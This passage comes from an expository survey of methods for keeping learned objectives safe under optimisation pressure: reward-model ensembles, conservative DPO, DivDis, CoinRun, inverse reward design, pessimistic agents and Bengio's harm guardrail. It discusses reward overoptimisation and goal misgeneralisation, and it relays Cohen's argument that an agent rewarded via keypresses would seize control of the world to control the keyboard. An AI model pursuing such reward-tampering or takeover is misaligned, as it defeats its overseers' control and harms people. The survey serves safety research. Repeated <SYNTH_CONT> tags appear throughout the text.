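Afrin and Shihab prove that the error scorers share can't be measured and subtracted using their scores alone. Suppose five scorers all give an ordinary burrito 3 and an unusual one 5, and these scores are correct. Now suppose they give the same scores, but the unusual burrito contains ricin and the true values are 5 for the ordinary burrito and 3 for the unusual one. Every scorer is then off by 2 on each burrito. All ten scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can tell the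 cases apart.

The general proof works the same way. It adds any adjustment that averages zero over the answers to their true quality, and subtracts the same adjustment from every scorer's error. The scores and their disagreement don't change, so the argument applies to the mean, the minimum and any other way of combining the scores. This is the ensemble version of the missing-hypothesis problem, and only outside evidence, such as a laboratory test for ricin, can resolve it.

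Comparing the ensemble with an outside check can also mislead, because the check's own random errors look exactly like errors that all the scorers share. Two checks with unrelated errors would solve this, because their errors cancel out when researchers multiply the two sets of results and average the products. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible checks, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the rankings tended slightly in opposite directions.

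In an audit of real reward models from several families, four scorers were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The researchers measured errors against another reward model, so some of the apparent overlap in errors may come from that model's own mistakes, and the true number could be higher.

Another audit used an objective standard, the correct answers to 120 GSM8K questions. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and five reward models rated them:

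| Method | Questions with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalised mean | 13 |

The mean and the minimum differed by only one question, which is far too little to favor either. About 44 questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every method missed most of the correct answers available. Ensembles of five scorers did slightly better than single scorers, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model's answers were right only about 3% of the time, and the result might be different with a stronger model.

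### Taking the minimum over language models

Overoptimisation can also occur in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The model learns to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. An answer's implicit score is how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did.

A February 2026 preprint by Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, applies the minimum to this method. It divides the preference data into separate parts, trains a language model on each, and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. It then rescales these figures to add up to 1. Leaving out a correction that puts the models on the same scale, an example with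 two models and three possible answers looks like this:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The combined system ranks B highest, since B is neither model's top choice but neither model rates it very unlikely. The mean ranks A and C above B, although one model rates A very unlikely and the other does the same for C. The minimums add up to only 0.40 because the models disagree, so the exact sampling method needs an average of 2.5 attempts to produce an answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" when it needs too many attempts.

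They prove that with enough models, the method competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers badly. The proof is for a simplified setting with a fixed, finite list of prompts and answers. The number of models it requires is

3.5 × ln(prompts × answers² / δ)

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With only 1,000 prompts, ten possible answers and a δ of 5%, that is 51 models. The practical experiments used two or three, and the main ones also combined the models word by word to save time. The theorem therefore doesn't explain their success.

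In the experiments, plain DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse, while the ensemble improved and then stayed level. On AlpacaEval2, an automated benchmark of instructions, the ensemble beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two other cautious methods had win rates of 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding more models to the ensemble eventually reduced quality, because each had less data to learn from. The comparison methods each train one model, so these results don't separate the benefit of taking the minimum from the benefit of having several models.

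### When cautious training seemed to backfire

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report that conservative training made later exploitation worse. "Conservative" here refers to β, a DPO setting that keeps the trained model close to the original, and not to taking the lowest score in an ensemble. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three values of β, then used reinforcement learning to raise its mean score from three smaller reward models. Because they optimised the mean, the results aren't evidence against using the lowest score.

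The paper measures damage by how far the reward rose relative to accuracy on GSM8K, summed over training. The damage was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. The paper reports this as a perfect and statistically significant correlation, but three values in random order would fall in this order one time in six. It reports no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance.

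The cause is also hard to identify because the penalty for drifting during the reinforcement learning stage increased with β too, so the three runs differed in both stages. The damage measure divides reward and accuracy by their starting values and adds up the gap between them only when it is positive. In one run the gap reached −3 million, most likely because a starting value was close to zero. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that the relative reward was below the relative accuracy, and the measure ignores those periods.

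Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to a higher β making the model's answers less varied, but their own proof shows that variety increases with β or stays the same, and the measured variety was almost identical in all three cases. The scorers did disagree more about the answers of models with a higher β, with an average spread of 2.09 for the highest and 1.80 for the lowest. A penalty for disagreement might therefore have helped, but they didn't try one.

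### Choosing between the mean and the minimum

The mixed results make sense if the minimum helps only with some kinds of error. An error that every scorer shares raises the mean and the minimum by the same amount, so neither protects against it. How well the minimum protects against errors that the scorers don't share depends on whether they disagree more about bad answers than about good ones.

Suppose five scorers disagree equally about every answer, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error of their mean score then has a standard deviation of 0.45. The lowest score is about 1.16 too low on average, which doesn't affect the ranking because the shift is the same for every answer. But its error has a standard deviation of 0.67, so the mean ranks answers more reliably. Taking the lowest score has an advantage when the scorers disagree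 mostly about overrated answers, because it then marks those answers down more than the others.

Coste and colleagues found the clearest advantage for caution with noisy labels and long reinforcement learning, which probably create that second situation. The mean did as well or better in most of the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, and the GSM8K audit didn't show which was better. For a long search, there is reason to prefer the minimum or a penalty for disagreement. For a modest search, giving the scorers different pretraining seems more useful than changing how to combine their scores.

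These results do not establish whether an ensemble contains the intended rule. In the experiments with a gold scorer, that scorer's choices defined the intended rule, and the small scorers learned from those choices. On GSM8K, the intended rule was to give the correct answer, which researchers could look up. The burrito problem has neither a gold scorer nor an answer to look up. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the padded summaries by examining the answers, because the ensemble's scores did not reveal them.

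## Proposals for a narrower boundary or a question to the user

An ensemble may not contain the intended rule. To limit the damage when it doesn't, some researchers propose drawing the concept's boundary more tightly around the positive examples. Others propose having the system search for alternatives to its first rule and ask a person which is right.

### Staying close to the examples

In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues consider several ways to get a normal screwdriver from a system that has seen 10,000 of them. One is generative adversarial training, in which one network makes objects and a second tries to tell them apart from the real screwdrivers, so the first has to make its objects increasingly similar to the examples. But a system may be much better at detecting differences than at avoiding them. If the first network can't obtain the exact shades of paint in the training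 set, the second can reject every screwdriver the first makes, though no user would mind the colour.

A system could avoid this by matching the examples only on their important features. It would compress the description of each screwdriver into a few numbers and generate new objects with similar numbers. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an item to a short code and rebuild it from that code, could do the compressing. But Taylor and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may have adversarial examples of its own, weird objects whose codes match those of ordinary screwdrivers. The compression may also drop something that matters. If none of the example burritos contains ricin, an autoencoder can rebuild them all without recording how much ricin each one contains.

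They thought that good anomaly detection, which flags items unlike the training examples, might catch some of these objects. The typicality penalty that Yu and colleagues later tested on language models is one such detector. But a detector also works by scoring items, so a hard enough search might find a strange item that it scores as normal.

The remaining suggestion is to count an item as positive only if it is unambiguously positive. A learner could do this with KWIK learning, but efficient methods exist only for simple families of rules. Another option is conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of possible labels that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. At that rate it would miss the true label for about 50 items in 1,000, and Taylor and colleagues, who considered the method, wanted guarantees for cases where even one error could be highly undesirable.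 Conformal prediction also assumes that the old and new items are mixed as if they had been shuffled together, which isn't true when a search chooses the new ones.

They are unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind. If no common principle underlies what people consider suitably cautious, any of these methods could succeed with screwdrivers and that would be little evidence that it would work with burritos.

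### Penalising a rule for everything it accepts

The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a more direct method. The false-positive penalty from the Arbital discussion failed because it counted only labelled items, whereas Turner's penalty counts everything the rule accepts. His classifier can answer "unknown" as well as naming a class, and training minimises

error on the examples + penalty for complexity + g(V)

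where V is the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class. The function g converts V into a penalty of a useful size, since V by itself would usually be too small to matter.

Suppose we describe a burrito by its moisture and ricin content, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The five examples have moisture between 40 and 60 and no ricin. A rule about moisture alone accepts 20% of all possible burritos, and adding "ricin below 1" reduces this to 0.2%. The penalty therefore favours the extra clause even though no label depends on ricin.

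Turner left g open. One natural choice is the number of positive examples multiplied by the logarithm of V. If the complexity penalty represents a rule's initial credibility, the formula becomes the size principle from Tenenbaum's number game. It has the same weakness, because excluding poisonous burritos gains almost nothing if they are a tiny share of what the rule accepts. The gain also depends on how ricin is scaled. If "ricin below 1" covers half the scale, the clause halves V instead of dividing it by a hundred.

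A computer can calculate V exactly for a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to an input, and each branch ends in a label. Suppose the input is one grey pixel with a value from 0 to 255, and the tree labels it "dog" at 200 or above and "unknown" otherwise. The tree accepts 56 of the 256 values as "dog", so V is 21.9%. With more pixels, the computer counts the possible inputs that reach each accepting branch and adds the counts, without running the tree on any input.

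A neural network has no branches to count. There are at least 10²⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and we learn little from sampling them at random because almost every sample is noise. Turner favoured compressing the images with an autoencoder and probing the compressed space to find the surface of the accepted region. This takes far less computation, but the amount still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with ten points along each of 20 dimensions has 10²⁰ points. He reported no experiment, and suggested starting with inputs so small that a computer could check them all.

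### Noticing a second rule

A system that asks questions can still ask the wrong ones, like the learner that kept asking about brightness when its user meant tanks. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, retell the tank fable with a network that has to detect tanks hidden in a forest. (The versions disagree even about the weather. Their own has the tanks in sunshine, and the 1998 account they quote has them under cloud.)

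Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner as one that keeps a set of plausible rules and asks about items on which the rules disagree. If the tanks in the training pictures were all in sunshine, a single picture of a tank under cloud would be more useful than any number of questions about brightness. A learner already considering both "tank" and "bright" as rules would ask about that picture straight away. It is harder to get the learner to consider "tank" when "bright" already explains every label.

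### Two heads that disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method for making a network produce a second rule. It gives the network two or more "heads", small output layers that each make a separate prediction from shared features. In the paper's running example, all the labelled photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, so a classifier can go by the animal or by the background. DivDis also needs unlabelled photographs of the kind the system will later be used on, including some of cows on sand.

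Training rewards each head for matching the labels. It also pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer says nothing about the other's. A further, optional term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label. The measure of dependence is mutual information, which is zero when two predictions are independent. If the unlabelled photographs contain the four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers, and the first head goes by background, the possibilities for the second head are:

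| Second head | How often the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also goes by background | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always contradicts the first head | 0% | 1 bit |
| Goes by the animal | 50% | 0 bits |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour the second row, but a head that always contradicts the first head still relies on the background. Rewarding independence favours the third row.

To choose between the heads, the system finds the unlabelled items on which their predictions differ most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. A single label, such as one for a cow on sand, can be enough. DivDis needed only one in an experiment with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the labelled images, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. On images that mixed these combinations, DivDis scored over 75%, while existing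 methods did no better than guessing (50%).

A harder test used photographs of land birds and water birds. Lee and colleagues removed every training photograph in which the background didn't match the bird, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations a method handled worst:

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two classifiers trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, with labels used to choose between them | 36.0% |
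| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row is relevant to the ensembles in the previous experiments. Extra labels hardly helped to choose between two ordinary classifiers, presumably because both had learned the background. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis outperformed two other methods that used 128.

DivDis correctly classified 90.4% of tumour slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides. It did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, while the best competitor reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it using group labels. Without those labels, the competitor's accuracy fell to 40.6%, while that of DivDis remained at 55.0%.

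### What the second rule depends on

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that results depend heavily on the unlabelled data. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) It compares DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that trains the second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled item. DivDis worked best when the unwanted rule was right about half of the unlabelled items, and D-BAT when it was wrong about all of them. Under other conditions, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. To pick the better method, a user would need to know how often the unwanted rule was right before anyone had identified that rule.

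If the two rules agree on every unlabelled item, neither method can separate them. This is likely in the burrito problem. If one kitchen burrito in a million is poisonous and the system has 10,000 unlabelled ones, there is a 99% chance that none of them is poisonous. The rules "any burrito" and "any burrito without poison" would then give the same answer for every one.

The choice of network mattered nearly as much. On the birds and on a set of household objects, using the second-best network instead of the best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Adding heads didn't make up for the difference. With the second-best network on the birds, DivDis was 49.4% accurate with two heads and 48.4% with five.

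Benoit and colleagues also prove that a varied collection of rules may not contain an accurate one. Suppose four unlabelled burritos are all good. Six possible rules accept exactly two of them, and a seventh rejects all four. Any two of these seven rules disagree on at least half of the burritos, yet none is right about more than two. In general, for n items there is a collection of 2n − 1 such rules, none right about more than half of the items. When two heads succeed, it is because the network already tends to learn features that people care about, such as the shapes of animals. It may not have a similar tendency to learn "not poisonous".

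### A coin in an unexpected place

Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, worked on extending concepts from a narrow training situation to new ones, which it calls concept extrapolation. Leask and colleagues recreated the tank fable with real images. They trained a classifier on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light, and it failed on unlabelled images that mixed the two. Their algorithm then used those images to produce a second rule. The two images on which the rules disagreed most were enough to show a person which rule identified tanks. The article includes sample pictures but no accuracy figures or explanation of how the algorithm works.

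*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from a later test, which used a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the test levels the coin can be anywhere. An agent with ordinary training ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

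Their method, ACE, looked at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there and produced two candidate rules. A person then saw a typical high-scoring image for each rule and picked one, which supplied a single bit of information. The agent practised on the new levels, using the chosen rule as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
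|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of the two rules | 65.42% |
| ACE, using the rule that the person picked | 71.70% |

The third row is close to Christiano's suggestion and gives two rules equal weight. Averaging produced half of the improvement over ordinary training, and the answer to one question produced the other half. An agent can often do well by both rules here because it can collect the coin on its way to the right.

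Some of the gain may have come from the extra practice on the new levels, which the ordinary agent didn't get. Practice doesn't explain all of it, because the ACE agent went back for a coin when the ordinary agent stayed stuck at the wall. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often an agent with the true reward would get the coin, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 28% is due to lava and monsters. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

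A simpler remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in the same game, training with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But the designer has to realise beforehand that the coin's position is ambiguous. ACE detected this ambiguity from the new levels, though it needed levels in which the position varied.

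### A strange item inside a narrow boundary

However narrow the boundary, a search for the cheapest burrito inside it will return a poisonous one if that is the cheapest the rule accepts. Turner's volume penalty is vulnerable to this because it controls only how much the rule accepts. It also has a problem in spaces with many dimensions. In a ball with 100 dimensions, for example, about 63% of the volume lies within the outermost 1% of the radius. Turner saw this as good news, because finding the surface is then nearly enough to measure the volume. But it also means that most of what a rule with a ball-shaped boundary accepts is close to the edge, even before any search pushes outwards.

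Arbital suggests being conservative about the method as well as the result. A system that could either cook a burrito from bought ingredients or build one with nanomachines would cook it, because that is how people usually make burritos. If only an unusual plan would work, the system would flag the unusual step for the user to check. This should stop many bizarre plans, but the user won't catch a poison they can't detect.

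Arbital also suggests treating an item as exceptional if it is the only accepted item with some special property that the search selects for, such as costing nothing. This would catch the cheap poisonous burrito. However, every item the system plans to make is special at least in that the system planned it, and Arbital doesn't explain how to keep the definition from ruling out everything.

Finding a second rule gives only partial protection. The DivDis tests measured how well a head labelled existing images, and nobody searched for the image that the chosen head would rate highest. Once the system has discarded the other heads, it relies on a single scorer again. It could keep two heads and require both to accept an image, which would limit it to cows on grass, but that protects against a strange cow only if at least one head rejects it. The CoinRun experiment is closer to the problem because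 the agent acted to maximise the rule it had chosen, though a video game offers few strange ways to get a coin.

### Questions about the wind

A system that looks for ambiguities in its training examples will find many. One paper on value learning gives the example of a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether the people in its examples need to have brains only after the programmers have lost interest. The labels leave all three questions equally open, but people consider only the last one important.

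DivDis reduces the number of candidate rules by considering only differences that show up in the unlabelled data. This works well in tests with two obvious features, such as bird and background. If ten features fitted the labels equally well and two heads used two different ones at random, one of the heads would use the intended feature only 20% of the time. The experiments don't show how well a system would do with that many candidate features, and more heads didn't help in the tests that Benoit and colleagues ran.

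*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a greedy method for choosing the most informative question in systems that combine neural networks with logical constraints. For each item and each possible answer, the method counts the rules that the answer would eliminate, then asks about the item with the highest count. According to the paper, this typically works well when the rules disagree in varied ways, but the paper gives no guarantee for the worst case.

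The four number rules show why. An answer of "out" for 7 removes three rules, so 7 has a count of three. So does 21, because an answer of "in" removes three. Either answer about 9 removes two, so the greedy method picks 7 or 21 over 9. But if the teacher means "primes from 3 to 19", the answer about 7 is "in", which removes only one rule, and the method can need three questions. Asking about 9 first always leaves two rules, and a second question decides between them.

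Counting the rules a question eliminates also favors a question that eliminates a hundred variations of a rule about wind over one that eliminates a single rule about brains. A better measure would multiply the chance that an answer changes what the system does by the harm this avoids. A question about wind with a 50% chance of avoiding a harm of size 1 is then worth 0.5, while a question about poison with a 1% chance of avoiding a harm of size 1,000 is worth 10. But to use this measure, the system must already know that poisoning people is much worse than getting the wind wrong, which is part of what its users are trying to teach it.

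The learner also has to find an item to ask about. It can construct one, though people find strange constructed items hard to label, or it can search a pool of existing ones. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) compares the two methods for a family of geometric rules. Under unfavourable conditions, a learner restricted to a pool needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error rate to ε, however large the pool. A learner that constructs its own items needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 1,000 labels versus 10, ignoring constant factors. Under better conditions, using a pool requires no more labels than construction does, but the useful items can be so rare that no pool size chosen in advance is sure to include them. A search through ordinary burritos for one that separates "safe" from "looks safe"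 could have this problem.

Current systems often don't notice that they should ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which look up sources and write reports, on requests with key information missing. Every agent most often went ahead without recognising the gap. When agents did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking the user. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers where the agent hadn't noticed the gap. The paper suggests that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where a guess is less likely to match what the user meant.

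## Proposals that act on the most cautious plausible theory

A system can't ask about every ambiguity, and it won't ask about the ones it fails to notice. Some researchers therefore have it keep several theories about what its users want or how the world works, and give the most cautious ones more influence over its actions than their probabilities alone would justify. This applies the worst-case criterion to actions.

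### A written reward as evidence

Engineers often tell a robot what to do by writing a reward function, which scores everything the robot might do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She pictures maps with only dirt and grass, so her reward ignores lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should consider both rewards equally likely to be what she wants, whichever one she wrote.

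The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. If w is the reward the designer really intends, then

P(written reward | w) is proportional to e^(s × V)

where V is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that setting, and s is the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. The exact calculation needs to know how well every other reward she could have written would have worked, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations pretends that the designer demonstrated the behaviour s times.

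The robot can be uncertain about lava and still enter it. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward treats lava as neutral and takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible rewards and have the robot plan for the worst of them.

### Crossing Lavaland

They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot entered a lava square.

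In the simpler tests, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. One version had a lava indicator that was never active in training. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The harder tests had no lava indicator. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted that reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, or trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned the reward according to its labels.

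Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, and reliably avoided it in the simple tests. The results were similar when the designer fitted the reward to the raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

The robot can find the worst reward for a whole route or separately for each square. Working square by square did much better in a pilot test. It needs only one sampled reward that is bad for lava, whereas the whole-route method needs a single reward that is the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

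The worst case also depends on where each reward has its zero. Suppose two sampled rewards score two actions like this:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst case | 2 | 1 |
| Reward 1, measured from "right" | 4 | 0 |
| Reward 2, measured from "right" | −1 | 0 |
| New worst case | −1 | 0 |

The same action as before still scores highest under each reward, but the worst-case choice has switched from left to right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by measuring rewards relative to average behaviour in training, though they expected the best reference point to vary with the situation. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), still lists several ways to compute the cautious plan.

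### An agent that expects the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies similar caution to theories about how the world works. The paper's agent is idealised and has unlimited computing power. It has a list of world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule.

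A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent ranks its world-models by weight and keeps the heaviest until their combined weight exceeds β. If the weights are 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, the agent keeps one model when β is 0.5, two when it is 0.8, three when it is 0.95 and all four when it is 0.995. The agent then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under the models it kept, and chooses the plan for which this is highest.

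Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.4 and the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent defers when the margin is 0.2 and acts alone when it is 0.5. The agent also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

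Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor rather than just imitate it. For example, suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions: heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

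### Events without precedent

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any event E that a program can detect within a set amount of computation, the agent will never be the first to cause it, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a second world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c is the ratio of its weight to the true model's. Because the two models agree until E happens, no earlier evidence can change that ratio. If β is high enough to keep the second model on the agent's list, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers.

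The designers don't have to describe the event or anticipate each poison, because one value of β covers every event whose c is large enough. The mentor can still cause any of these events, and the theorem doesn't protect against an event happening again.

The necessary β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help, because w would then be the true model's weight after all that evidence. More complicated events tend to have a smaller c and so require a higher β.

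In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2020) gives an argument that he thinks needs much less pessimism. An agent might suspect that its reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied, or only on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that gives enough weight to the second hypothesis would take over the world, if it could, to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still considers the first hypothesis expects a low reward from taking over, because the operators would hate it.

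### How far the true theory can fall

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned this approach into a guardrail, a check on each action that another system proposes. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that testing systems for bad behaviour is useful but not sufficient. The guardrail keeps a shortlist of theories and rejects an action if the probability of harm under any of them exceeds a set limit. This protects users if the true theory is on the shortlist. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designers need to know how low the true theory's weight might fall through bad luck.

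Bengio and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior (its weight after the data) never falls below δ times its prior (its weight before). The proof uses the value of 1/posterior. Suppose the true theory gives heads a probability of 0.5, a rival gives it 0.9, and each theory has a prior of 0.5, so 1/posterior starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's posterior is 0.357 and 1/posterior is 2.8. After tails, the posterior is 0.833 and 1/posterior is 1.2. The average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2, the starting value.

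In general, the number's average never rises when the true theory generates the data, so the chance that the number ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one in twenty chance of growing twentyfold, someone could buy the stock, sell it if it reached that price, and make money on average.

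With a prior of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, the number starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, a posterior of 0.0005. A guardrail that keeps every theory with a posterior above 0.0005 therefore has at least a 95% chance of always keeping the true one. Fewer than 2,000 theories can exceed that cutoff at once. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, the real risk of an action can't be higher than the highest risk predicted by any theory it keeps. The 5% chance of failure covers the system's whole lifetime and every action it considers. The α rule described earlier keeps all the theories that pass such a cutoff, and sometimes more, so the guarantee also holds for any α below δ times the prior.

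A simpler rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the risk that the theory predicts, and uses the risk from the theory with the highest product. If one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts a 1% risk, while another has 0.1 and predicts 50%, the products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses 50%. The rule provably works with enough data if the data are independent draws from a fixed source. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and a system that chooses its own actions doesn't collect independent data.

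The shortlist also helps with harm that goes unrecorded. Until the recording first fails, the theory about real harm will probably stay on the list alongside the one about recorded harm if α is small enough. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with them.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options. Each option had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features earned reward. There were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The agent learned about the list from the rewards, which included random noise. It sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes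 for each setting.

A guardrail that knew the true list almost eliminated explosions when the permitted risk per action was low enough. At a 10% limit, explosions were common even with perfect knowledge, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

When the guardrail averaged the theories' predictions, the agent never exploded under strict limits but often did under loose ones. The worst-case guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected very few actions, and the agent exploded often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse.

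The experiment therefore doesn't show that the worst-case guardrail is better than averaging. The setup favoured averaging, since the researchers drew the hidden list from the distribution the agent used as its prior. In the burrito problem, the main reason to prefer the worst case was that the weights might be wrong.

In the experiment, each theory had a prior of about 0.001, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With larger values, the shortlist still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the shortlist usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

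### A missing theory or an unknown prior

All of these designs need a theory on the list that is at least nearly right. In Lavaland, if the designer described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no reward on the list would match what she wanted, because the method considers only weighted sums of those values. Cohen and Hutter can include every computable world-model, but then no computer can calculate the weights exactly.

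Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the true theory is missing. Suppose a harm has a 50% chance of occurring each time, but the only two theories put it at 70% and 30%. Each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each non-occurrence divides them by the same amount. The odds never settle, and each theory repeatedly gets almost all the weight. Whenever the 70% theory falls below the cutoff, the guardrail reports a risk of 30%, which is too low. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum commentary on the result, asks whether anyone can enforce the guarantee's conditions without assuming what it is supposed to establish.

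Even if the true theory is on the list, the designers don't know its prior. A cutoff of 0.0005 gives very different guarantees depending on what the prior is:

| Prior of the true theory | Guaranteed chance of always keeping it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0005 or less | none |

A preference for simple theories can make a theory's prior very small. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its prior, a clause about poison that takes 20 digits divides the prior by about a million. The clause would reduce a prior of 0.01 to about 0.00000001, and a 95% guarantee needs a cutoff 20 times smaller than that. Cohen and Hutter's bound has the same difficulty with both w and c. In inverse reward design, the sample size acts as the cutoff. If 1% of plausible rewards penalise lava, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

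### When caution forbids everything

A cutoff low enough to keep the true theory also keeps more theories that count harmless actions as harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to solving this. Until it is solved, the robot's behavior when every route is unfamiliar depends on the reference point. If the starting square has the same value under every reward, the robot tends to stay there.

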